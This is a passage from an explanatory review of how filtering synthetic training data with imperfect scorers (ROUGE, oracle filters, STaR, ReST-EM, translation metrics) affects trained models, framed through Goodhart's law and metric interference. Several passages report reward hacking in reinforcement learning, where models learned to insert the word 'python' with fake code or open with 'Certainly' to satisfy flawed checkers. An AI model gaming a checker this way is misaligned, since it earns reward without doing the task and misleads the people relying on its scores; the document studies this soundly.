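A model trained without a filter copies the generator. Even a perfect filter only halves the error, because it removes every example from the region where the generator is wrong, leaving no correct labels there to train on. The theory would instead predict a perfect model in every row, since the generator's error rate of 0.2 is always below the breakdown point.

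The two imperfect filters are equally accurate, but the one whose mistakes differ from the generator's is much better. A weaker correlation with the generator helps here, which fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' explanation that Llama-3 failed as a filter because it was too weakly correlated with the generator.

In practice, generators are less rigid than this, and one that samples several outputs for a hard input may occasionally get it right. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a linear generator trained on 100, 300 or 900 real examples labelled new data probabilistically, so some labels should be correct even on inputs it usually gets wrong. Training on the data kept by a perfect filter worked as well as training on real data.

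Feng and colleagues also tried filters tilted by 7.5 and 15 degrees. With the 15-degree filter, the trained model did best at about 10,000 examples and got worse with more. They call this surprising and do not explain it. Under their theory, more data should only help below the breakdown point. Patterned errors can explain why the improvement stops, since extra data averages out random noise but not a tilt, but they don't fully explain the decline. Dohmatob and colleagues found that error can rise with more data in a related regression problem when training includes a penalty on large weights, so the penalty may be partly responsible.

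Other assumptions matter too, such as Feng and colleagues' assumption throughout that the classes are equally common. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, let the chance of a wrong label depend on the input. They found that some common methods still learn well from such labels, but linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, usually falls short of the best accuracy unless the classes are equally common.

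The clearest evidence that the pattern of errors matters comes from reinforcement learning. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals using checkers that made different kinds of mistake. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write fake Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Hardly any answers contained the word at the start, so the checker's initial error rate did not predict this. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer also caused collapse, whereas one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but only stalled learning.

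In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. A single round of filtering gives a model less opportunity to exploit a pattern in those errors than reinforcement learning does. But ROUGE's errors clearly have a pattern, since they depend on wording, so two filters with the same $\phi$ and $\psi$ could produce quite different models.

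### Using the theory with ROUGE scores

A summary is rarely just right or wrong, so Feng and colleagues extended the breakdown point to scores between 0 and 1. Let $s$ be the ROUGE-1 score of a summary, and let $q$ be 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 if not. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all the summaries, they define

$$p = 1-\mathbb{E}[s], \qquad \phi = \frac{\mathbb{E}[qs]}{1-p}, \qquad \psi = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-s)]}{p}$$

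In effect, a summary with a score of 0.6 counts as 60% right and 40% wrong. Suppose four summaries score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter keeps the top two. The average score is 0.4, so $p$ is 0.6. The average of $qs$ is (0.6 + 0.5)/4 = 0.275, so $\phi$ is 0.275/0.4, or about 0.69. The average of $q(1-s)$ is (0.4 + 0.5)/4 = 0.225, so $\psi$ is 0.225/0.6, or 0.375. The breakdown point is about 0.65, just above $p$, so this filter is accurate enough.

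With these definitions, $p$ is below $p^*$ exactly when the kept summaries have an average score above 0.5. In the example, their average is 0.55. But a ROUGE-1 score of 0.5 has no special significance for a summary. The BBC summaries scored about 0.3 on average, so a random selection of them would average well below 0.5. The theory would predict that training on such a selection produces a useless model, yet the model trained on a large random selection nearly matched the generator.

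$p^*$ can still be used to rank filters, as Feng and colleagues did. For a given set of summaries, however, $p^*$ increases with the average ROUGE-1 score of the summaries the filter keeps. An oracle filter that keeps the highest-scoring summaries must therefore have the highest $p^*$ of any filter with the same selection rate. The experiment found that training on summaries with higher ROUGE-1 scores produced models with higher ROUGE-1 scores.

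This reasoning is circular as a test of quality because it treats ROUGE as the truth, so it cannot reveal faults in ROUGE. In the earlier library example, the false summary scored 0.93 and the true one 0.27. If those two summaries were the whole dataset, $p^*$ would be 0.90 for a filter that kept the false one and 0.20 for a filter that kept the true one.

The eigenvalue experiment avoids this problem because a computer can check whether each answer is within the margin. For summaries, developers could ask people to judge whether outputs randomly sampled from the generator are acceptable, then work out how often the filter keeps the acceptable ones and the unacceptable ones. A few hundred judgements would give a rough estimate of $\phi$ and $\psi$ that doesn't depend on ROUGE being right.

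## What the filter assumes about reference answers

An oracle filter needs a reference answer for every input it scores. Developers who have those answers could train on them directly and skip generating and scoring synthetic data. Researchers give several reasons for filtering instead. A model may learn more easily from model-written text, the reference may contain only a final answer, and developers can use one reference to check many different outputs.

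### Why not train on the references?

The best evidence that model-written answers can be better training data than human-written ones comes from *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023). The paper used Google's PaLM 2 models and MATH, a set of competition problems. For about 5,000 questions that the model had solved correctly at least once, the researchers trained on one human-written solution each, then separately on one correct model-written solution each, chosen at random. The model-written solutions gave better test results. Both training sets covered the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain the difference, though it might in the BBC news experiment.

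Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions are more "in-distribution", or closer to what the model would have written. But a smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the larger model's solutions than from human ones, so the solutions need not be the model's own.

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) found a less consistent advantage. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved. The versions trained on model outputs went through five rounds, and the one trained on human solutions went through one.

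| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human-written solutions | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| All model outputs | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Correct model outputs only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Correct outputs plus extra attempts at failed problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |

On school mathematics, training on filtered outputs worked no better than training on human solutions. It worked better on Python, but the training set had only 374 problems. The model trained on human programs solved 92.5% of those problems and did worse than the original model on new ones, so it had probably memorized the training problems. Filtering may have helped on Python mainly by supplying several correct programs per problem.

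The extra attempts in the last row came from a copy of the original model. On GSM8K, it could make 56,000 attempts per round at the problems that the trained model had failed. The researchers used the reference answers to pick out its correct attempts too, so the improvement came from more computation and checking, without any new human solutions.

### When the reference is only a final answer

Many datasets record the final answer to a question, such as 42 or option (b), but not the reasoning that leads to it. Training on such answers teaches a model to answer without reasoning first. A filter can use the same answers to select reasoning that the model wrote itself.

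Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential version of this method in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for every training question before answering. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model.

A model learns nothing this way from questions it never gets right. For those questions, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model to justify it. They removed the hint before training, as if the model had found the answer unaided. They call this rationalization.

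On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J got 60.0% right after training on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them. On GSM8K, GPT-J got 5.8% after training on final answers alone and 10.7% with STaR. GSM8K also contains human-written solutions, but Zelikman and colleagues did not compare STaR with training on them. Their results therefore show that reasoning is better training data than bare answers, but not whether model-written reasoning is better than human-written reasoning.

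STaR is also described as training on less of the data, 86.7% of CommonsenseQA and 28.7% of GSM8K. These figures count only the questions that survived the filter. The filter also needed reference answers for the questions it discarded, because it had to check the model's attempts against them. A developer who had answers to only 28.7% of the GSM8K questions could not have reproduced the GSM8K result.

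### One reference can check many outputs

The strongest argument for filtering is that a reference answer can be reused. In every round, Singh and colleagues generated 32 solutions to each MATH problem and compared them all with that problem's reference answer. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. Their method, ReST-EM, did better with several rounds and many solutions per problem than with one round and one solution per problem.

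Filtering synthetic data can get more out of a small number of reference answers. One round of ReST-EM produced a significant gain with only 1,000 MATH questions. Singh and colleagues still list two limitations. The method needs a moderately large set of problems, which people would have to collect for each new task, and it needs some way to score the outputs.

For hard problems, ReST-EM samples more attempts, while STaR supplies the answer as a hint. Each team tried the other's approach and rejected it because it produced too many correct answers with faulty reasoning. According to *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), the assumption that a correct answer implies correct reasoning holds in arithmetic but fails in most logical reasoning tasks.

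### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning uses reference answers in much the same way, but also learns from the wrong outputs. One example is Med-U1, a medical model that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2025. For each question, the model writes eight answers. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, with further rewards for format and sometimes for length. The training algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the others in its group:

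$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct and only correctness counts. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the normalized rewards are about 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the reference answer. Zelikman and colleagues supplied hints because of this same limitation.

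The 7-billion-parameter version of Med-U1 solved 57.6% of a set of medical calculations, compared with 43.3% for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions it averaged 37.8%, compared with 32.9%. It also did better on open-ended questions, but the researchers used exact match and ROUGE-L as both rewards and test scores for those, so metric interference may explain part of the improvement.

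This kind of training removes the need for people to write out reasoning, but each question still needs a known answer or some other reliable check. Yi and colleagues point out that many important tasks have no such check. Developers often present the training as a way to do without human data, and Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as proof that it works without extensive human-annotated examples.

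The simpler filtering method is still in use. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and reports that selecting only for accuracy often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct.

### How many labels the news experiment used

The news experiment did not reuse its references, because each article had only one synthetic summary. Feng and colleagues gave the generator only an eighth of the human summaries, to reflect a world where models produce text much faster than people can annotate it. But in that world, most articles would have no human summary, so the oracle filter could not score their synthetic ones.

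The table shows how many human summaries each method used, including those used to train the generator and the filter. It excludes the test set, which was the same for all methods.

| Method | Human summaries used |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | About 38,000 |
| Random selection | About 38,000 |
| Self-selection by the generator | About 38,000 |
| Selection by the tuned Llama-3 | About 307,000 |
| Oracle filter | About 307,000 |
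| Training on all the human summaries | About 307,000 |

The oracle filter used as many human summaries as direct training and slightly outscored it at the strictest selection rate. This is evidence that filtering can make better use of a fixed set of human summaries, but not that it reduces how many are needed. Self-selection was the only method that beat the generator without using more human summaries.

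Researchers could test whether an oracle filter can save labels with an experiment that Feng and colleagues did not try. They would fix the total at 38,000 human summaries, train the generator on some of them, and use the rest to pick the best of several generated summaries for each remaining article.

The paper calls access to the truth an "overly restrictive" assumption for practical applications, so its theory covers filters without that access. The oracle filter's results in the news experiment are therefore best understood as an estimate of how well selection could work, as measured by ROUGE-1.

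### Tasks with many good answers

A reference answer is most useful when every correct output must agree with it. A mathematics problem may have many valid solutions, but a program can ignore the steps and compare the final number with the reference. One reference is then enough to check any number of attempts, and a mismatch almost always means that the attempt is wrong.

A reference summary is only one of many good summaries, and generating more outputs doesn't change that. If the reference emphasizes the cost of a new railway, best-of-50 selection will pick the summary closest to that emphasis and may discard a better one about the route.

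Filtering can work for a task with many good answers if a test accepts all of them. ReST-EM filtered programs by running them on test cases, which accept any program that behaves correctly, however it is written. Summaries have no similar test that accepts all the good ones and rejects the rest.

Even tasks with one official answer are sometimes ambiguous. Zelikman and colleagues mention a CommonsenseQA question about a man who buys coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the official answer is the train station. A filter would throw out sensible reasoning that led to the answer "airport".

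### Faults in the references

A freelance writer takes about 15 minutes to write a good reference summary, according to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*. At that rate, the 307,000 summaries in the news experiment would take about 77,000 hours. Large datasets therefore usually use text written for another purpose as references.

For XL-Sum, Hasan and colleagues used rules to extract summaries from the openings of BBC articles. The summary had to be one of the first two paragraphs, at least 95% of it had to be bold text or links, and the rest of the article had to be at least twice as long. XSum, an older BBC dataset, uses the first line of the article as the summary. Hasan and colleagues avoided this because the first line often contained the author's name or the date of the last update.

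The XSum references are openings that BBC journalists wrote to introduce their stories, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the article. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check the references for 500 articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. One reference dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was true but not in the article. The researchers presumed that the references were factually correct and did not check them against outside sources.

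When models imitate this habit, most of what they add is false. The best model in the study added unsupported content about as often as the journalists did, but more than 90% of its additions were false.

The problem is smaller in XL-Sum. In 72% of the XSum references, annotators working for Hasan and colleagues found details that a reader could not infer from the article. The share in the English part of XL-Sum was about half that. The XSum figures therefore overstate the faults in the data that Feng and colleagues used.

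Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked people to rate the XSum reference summaries alongside model summaries. The annotators judged only 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by an instruction-tuned GPT-3. The references averaged 3.00 out of 5 for relevance, while the GPT-3 summaries averaged 4.28. Two models fine-tuned on the references produced faithful summaries less than 60% of the time.

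The researchers also put five XSum references into GPT-3's prompt as examples. The share of faithful summaries fell from 97% to 77%, while relevance barely changed and coherence improved. This is fairly direct evidence that the references teach models to add unsupported content. The problem is how the dataset was built, not human writing in general. When Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize some of the articles, annotators rated their summaries about as highly as the model's.

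Models also did well in other studies from the period. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of models fine-tuned on summarization datasets. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) reports that summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more fluent and factual than human-written references across a range of tasks. References for reasoning can be weak too. In Zelikman and colleagues' study, crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get people to write good explanations.

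Filtering can keep some of these unsupported details out of the training data, but it also scores a summary higher if it guesses them correctly. If the generator already writes better summaries than the references, selecting the ones closest to the references can make the training data worse. This is probably common now, since current models are much stronger than GPT-3.

### Working without human references

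A developer without human references can have a stronger model write substitutes. Xu and colleagues did this to evaluate small models, using summaries by Qwen1.5-72B and Llama-2-70B as the references. They measured how well ROUGE-L's ranking of systems agreed with human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On XSum, switching from the original references to Qwen's raised agreement on relevance from 0.26 to 0.71 but lowered agreement on coherence from 0.68 to 0.50.

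These figures describe rankings of whole systems, so they are weak evidence of how well a filter would judge single summaries. The substitutes may also favour models that write like the substitutes' author. Xu and colleagues averaged over two reference models partly because models from the same family tend to produce similar text and so score higher.

The case for training directly on the references is stronger when a strong model has summarized every article, because its summaries are likely to be better than the weaker generator's closest imitations. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own filtered ones, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions.

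When a question has a short answer but no reference, a model can answer it many times and use the most common answer as the reference. Zelikman and colleagues suggested this as a way to run STaR on questions without known answers. This method fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

A filter can also compare the output with its source instead of a reference. Maynez and colleagues checked summaries against their articles using an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Its scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.43, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1. When they used it to choose among four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. Average ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

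That is a modest improvement, but a system can get a perfect entailment score by copying the first sentence of an article, which always follows from the article. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend combining entailment with a reference-based score such as ROUGE. Goyal and colleagues found that neither reference-based nor reference-free scores could reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries.

Amin and colleagues study a setting where developers can check answers reliably but have only a poor source of new answers. In each round, the model attempts every problem and a checker keeps the correct attempts. The problems the model failed go to a "weak labeler", which could be a person or another model. The labeler must get some minimum share of these right, but nobody needs to know which ones. The model then trains on its own correct attempts and all of the labeler's answers.

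If the labeler solves at least 10% of the remaining failed problems each round, less than 1% of the original set remains after 44 rounds. The proof assumes that the model learns its training data perfectly, that the checker never makes a mistake, and that the labeler's success rate never falls below 10%, even though the remaining problems get harder. Amin and colleagues concede that people working unaided would probably do worse and worse, but argue that they could keep up by correcting the improving model's near misses. In the GSM8K experiment, the labeler kept up because its total number of tries stayed the same while the number of problems fell.

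This arrangement reduces the need for good human solutions but not for a reliable checker. In mathematics, the checker usually compares answers with a reference answer. The arrangement would not work for summaries without a dependable way to tell good ones from bad.

Yi and colleagues allow the checker to be wrong. Their filter has only a rough estimate of the true answer, as a stronger model or a human reviewer might, and accepts any output within a margin of that estimate. Suppose the true rule is that y is twice x, give or take some noise, but the filter estimates y as 2.1 times x. For an x of 10, its estimate is 21, and with a margin of 3 it accepts anything from 18 to 24. It would reject most outputs of a generator that had learned to multiply by 2.6, which average 26. Yi and colleagues prove that one round of such filtering can improve a model trained on little real data, because it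 removes many of the generator's worst errors. However, the filter's own error, here the extra 0.1, can carry over to the retrained model.

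## What a high score selects besides quality

In Yi and colleagues' example, the filter keeps whatever is close to its estimate, so any error in the estimate carries over into the data it keeps. Any filter that keeps the highest-scoring outputs has a similar problem if the score is imperfect, because outputs can score high for reasons other than quality.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

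People often associate the law with cheating, such as teachers who change test scores. But cheating isn't necessary. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the measure is imperfect, so selecting for high values also selects for the measure's errors.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over its usual range but not at extreme values.
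- Causal: someone acts to raise the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the measure.

In a single round, the generator produces its outputs before they are scored, so it can't adapt them to the filter. Regressional and extremal effects can still occur. For instance, a ROUGE-1 score of 0.95 against a BBC reference more likely means that the generator memorized the reference than that it wrote an excellent summary.

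### How much of a high score is quality

Suppose a summary's score is part quality and part everything else, with all three measured in standard deviations from their averages. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

$$S = \rho\,Q + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$$

Here $S$ is the score, $Q$ is quality, and $E$ is everything else that affects the score, such as length, wording and luck. Assume that $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed.

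Keeping the top 12.5% of summaries raises the average score by 1.65 standard deviations. If ρ, the correlation between score and quality, is 0.5, average quality rises by 0.82 standard deviations and the part of the score unrelated to quality rises by 1.43. The filter improves the data but selects more strongly for things unrelated to quality than for quality. The two increases would be equal only if ρ were about 0.71.

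The table shows how this changes with the selection rate when ρ is 0.5.

| Share kept | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in everything else | Correlation of score and quality among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| 12.5% | 1.65 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.18 |

Stricter selection keeps raising quality, but it raises everything else that affects the score in the same proportion. It also makes the score less useful for comparing the remaining summaries. Selection works less well when the score is more weakly correlated with quality. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between ROUGE-1 and faithfulness. At that correlation, keeping the top 12.5% of summaries raises quality by 0.33 standard deviations and everything else by 1.61.

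The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it isn't really Goodhart's law when the top scorer on an imperfect measure isn't the best. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so the tallest player won't be the best, but average ability may still rise with height across the whole range. Selecting players by height hasn't made height a worse guide than it already was.

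This objection to the name is reasonable, and the mathematics partly supports it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when quality and error follow independent bell curves, the correlation among the top scores falls to zero, but extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because average quality keeps rising. However, while a coach who picks a tall player cares only how well that player plays, a model learns from everything in its training examples, so the rise of 1.43 in everything else matters too.

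### When stricter selection lowers quality

Selection can also lower quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the error to depend on quality, and find that in the bell-curve case selection still raises quality as long as quality varies more than the error does. If the error varies more and tends to be negative for the best outputs, their formula implies that ρ can fall below zero, in which case selection lowers quality. This could happen with a generator that writes better summaries than the references, because its best summaries may differ most from them.

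El-Mhamdi and Hoang also study heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The highest scores then come mostly from huge errors. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring candidates. Their rough calculation suggests that if score and quality have a correlation of 0.9 over the whole dataset, keeping less than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%.

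Errors in ROUGE scores can't follow a power law because the score never exceeds 1, but a small group of misleadingly high scores can have a similar effect. Suppose 1% of summaries score nearly 1 because their references consist of a stock sentence that the generator has memorized. These summaries make up 2% of the training data if the filter keeps half of all summaries, 8% if it keeps one in eight, and 100% if it keeps one in a hundred.

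### Which errors the model learns

Some of the score differences unrelated to quality do little harm. Suppose a generator writing about closures uses "close" and "shut" equally often, whatever the article, and the filter keeps a summary only if its verb matches the reference. If the references also use each verb half the time, the kept summaries are still evenly split. The filter discards half the data because of chance differences in wording, but it doesn't change how the model will write.

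If 80% of the references say "close", then 80% of the kept summaries do too, and the model learns to prefer that word. Systematic errors point in the same direction each time, so they don't average out over many examples as random errors do, and the model learns them. A preference for "close" is harmless, but a bad habit shared by the references, such as adding details that are not in the article, would be more serious.

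The ROUGE-1 formula also creates systematic errors. If an output of $L$ words shares $M$ words with a reference of $K$ words, F1 is $2M/(L+K)$. Adding a word to the output raises F1 on average if the word's chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. For a summary that scores 0.3, a typical value in the news experiment, that threshold is 15%. Words such as "the" and "in" easily exceed it until the summary contains as many of them as a typical reference does, and the main names and phrases in the article often exceed it too. A ROUGE-1 filter can therefore favour summaries padded with common words and copied phrases.

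Length can distort other scores too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. If the model has learned to use length as a sign of quality, selecting by its score produces longer answers that are no better.

In reinforcement learning, a model can fully adopt a checker's quirk. Egashira and colleagues ran one experiment with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open its answers with the word, and its arithmetic stayed mostly correct. But because the word alone earned the reward, training did little to improve the model further. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Systematically rejecting correct answers did less damage.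 When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as usual.

Wording can account for much of an apparent improvement. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who trained a model against a scorer that rates each step of the model's reasoning. When the researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in score disappeared.

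One round of filtering can't amplify a habit nearly as much as reinforcement learning can. If the filter keeps 12.5% of outputs, a habit can become at most eight times as common, so one that appears in 0.1% of the generator's outputs can appear in at most 0.8% of the training data. Reinforcement learning applies the same reward at every step, which is how the fake Python code could go from very rare to dominant.

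### How ranking removes hard articles

Ranking summaries of different articles favours articles whose references are easy to match, such as football reports, even if all the summaries are equally good.

Suppose half the articles in a dataset are routine and half are unusual. Summaries of the routine articles have an average ROUGE-1 score of 0.40, and summaries of the unusual ones average 0.25. In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The two groups of summaries are equally good, and the routine group scores higher only because its references are easier to guess.

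| Share of summaries kept | Routine articles among those kept | Unusual articles among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 25% | 90% | 10% |
| 12.5% | 95% | 5% |

These numbers are invented, and the extent of this effect in real summaries is inferred, not measured. Feng and colleagues use a shift in the mix of articles to explain why self-selection worked, but they don't report which kinds of articles their oracle filter kept. The effect may also be partly beneficial. Some references are hard to match because they contain details that aren't in the article and can't be inferred from it, and dropping those articles might improve the data. However, ROUGE-1 can't distinguish them from articles that are difficult to summarize.

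In reasoning tasks, the filter usually keeps correct answers. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) compared a model's self-generated training data for these tasks with the original data. The self-generated data had a smaller share of difficult problems and fewer sequences with unusually high or low perplexity, and its answers tended to be shorter.

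Self-generated training data can lean heavily toward easy problems. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) studied models that work with both images and text. The original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but in the data the models generated, 51.1% of the examples came from the easiest level and almost none came from the hardest.

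Generating several answers per question still leaves easy questions overrepresented if the filter keeps every correct answer. With four attempts per question, a question the model gets right 90% of the time yields an average of 3.6 training examples, while one it gets right 5% of the time yields 0.2. Singh and colleagues' cap of ten correct solutions per problem reduces the excess of easy examples, but it can't supply solutions to problems the model never solves.

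As with model collapse, an average test score can hide the damage, especially if most of the test articles are routine.

### Testing a model with the score that chose its data

If researchers filter training data with a score and then test the trained model with the same score, the model gets credit for both the quality and the irrelevant features that the score selected. This is called metric interference, a term that *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) also uses when the filtering and testing scores are different but related.

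Scores for training and scores for evaluation have developed separately. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) finds that less than 10% of the two fields' citations are to each other's papers. Yet he argues that the two kinds of score do the same job and have the same weaknesses, including a tendency to rely on spurious correlations.

Pombal and colleagues measured the effect in machine translation. From 10 million existing translation pairs, they selected four sets of 80,000, one at random and the others by taking the pairs ranked highest by CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. These metrics are neural networks that estimate translation quality, and the versions used for filtering do not need a reference. They then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on each set and evaluated the resulting models with nine metrics.

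The table shows seven of the nine scores for English to Chinese. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX are the versions that don't use references. COMET and BLEURT are neural scores that use references, while chrF measures overlap in short sequences of characters. Lower is better for MetricX and higher for the rest.

| Data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
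| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 24.36 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 62.73 | 26.57 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 26.13 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 24.04 | 23.07 |

The model trained on each filter's selection ranked first on that filter's own score. The same was true of the two scores not shown, which are the versions of xCOMET and MetricX that use references. Filtering improved on random selection in 25 of 27 comparisons. In the other two, the xCOMET model's BLEURT score and the MetricX model's chrF score fell slightly.

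Most of the improvement therefore seems real. The CometKiwi model gained 5.2 points over random selection on CometKiwi, but beat the MetricX model by only 0.9. On all three filtering scores, the winner's lead over the next-best model was less than a fifth of its gain over random selection. The interference could still be larger than these leads suggest, because the runner-up's score may also be inflated if the two filters favour similar features.

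No two filters' selections shared more than about 3% of their combined pairs, and the xCOMET and MetricX selections had almost nothing in common. This suggests that a very high score depends heavily on the scorer. But a pool of 10 million pairs might contain far more than 80,000 excellent translations, in which case good filters could pick different ones.

Pombal and colleagues focus on English to Chinese because the effects were stronger there, and say that the other three language pairs support similar conclusions. In those pairs, however, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection usually came first even on xCOMET and MetricX. From German to English, the models trained on data selected with xCOMET and MetricX did worse than the one trained on randomly selected data, even on the metric used to select their data.

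The clearest warning comes from English-to-German translation. Filtering by xCOMET raised the model's xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0, but five of the seven scores outside the xCOMET family got worse, including chrF, which fell from 50.8 to 39.6. Researchers who tested this model only with xCOMET would have concluded that the filter worked.

### Interference when a score chooses the final output

The distortion is larger when the score is used to choose the outputs themselves. In a second experiment, Pombal and colleagues had a translation model, Tower-v2-7B, write 20 candidate translations of each sentence. They picked the candidate that agreed best with the others according to a given score, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Compared with greedy decoding, choosing by COMET for English to Chinese raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75 and BLEU from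 44.46 to 40.21.

One likely reason is that when a score picks the final translation, any random error in the chosen candidate's score directly affects the result. A filter affects a model only through thousands of training examples, so random errors in individual scores largely cancel out.

A fall in word overlap doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Tan, Mitani and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and used CometKiwi to choose one (*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, 2025). In the widely spoken languages they tested, the overlap metrics BLEU and a variant of chrF peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. But when four bilingual annotators rated 50 English passages translated into Japanese, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rating rose from 44.7 with one candidate to 67.4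 with 1,024. It then rated higher than a model twice its size that wrote only one translation, though smaller models never overtook larger ones on BLEU or chrF.

Icelandic showed the opposite pattern. The neural scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, even though many of the chosen translations were garbled and mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. BLEU and chrF fell sharply for every model except the largest, correctly indicating worse translations. Neither kind of score was reliable in both cases.

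Human ratings also support Pombal and colleagues' concern. In a 2024 translation competition covering 11 language pairs, a Tower system that used COMET to choose its outputs ranked first in every pair by automatic scores, but not by human judgments. Evaluating with a different metric isn't enough if the two metrics have similar biases, so Pombal and colleagues propose a statistical correction called MintAdjust.

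### What this means for ROUGE experiments

Feng and colleagues used the same measure for selection and testing in their eigenvalue experiment. This was not a problem there, because the measure was the distance from the true answer, which is exactly what they wanted to reduce. In their news experiment and Yi and colleagues' later version, the measure was ROUGE-1, which is only a proxy for a good summary.

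In the news results, only the oracle filter chose summaries by ROUGE-1, the score used in the test, so its lead over the other filters may be exaggerated. Self-selection's improvement over the generator was smaller, but it can't be due to using ROUGE-1 twice, because self-selection chose by perplexity.

The translation results give some reason to think that much of the oracle filter's gain is real, because filtering by a score usually brought little or no extra advantage on that same score. But those filters did not use references. The oracle filter kept summaries that resembled BBC openings, and the test measured resemblance to other BBC openings, so the model could gain simply by picking up the BBC's style.

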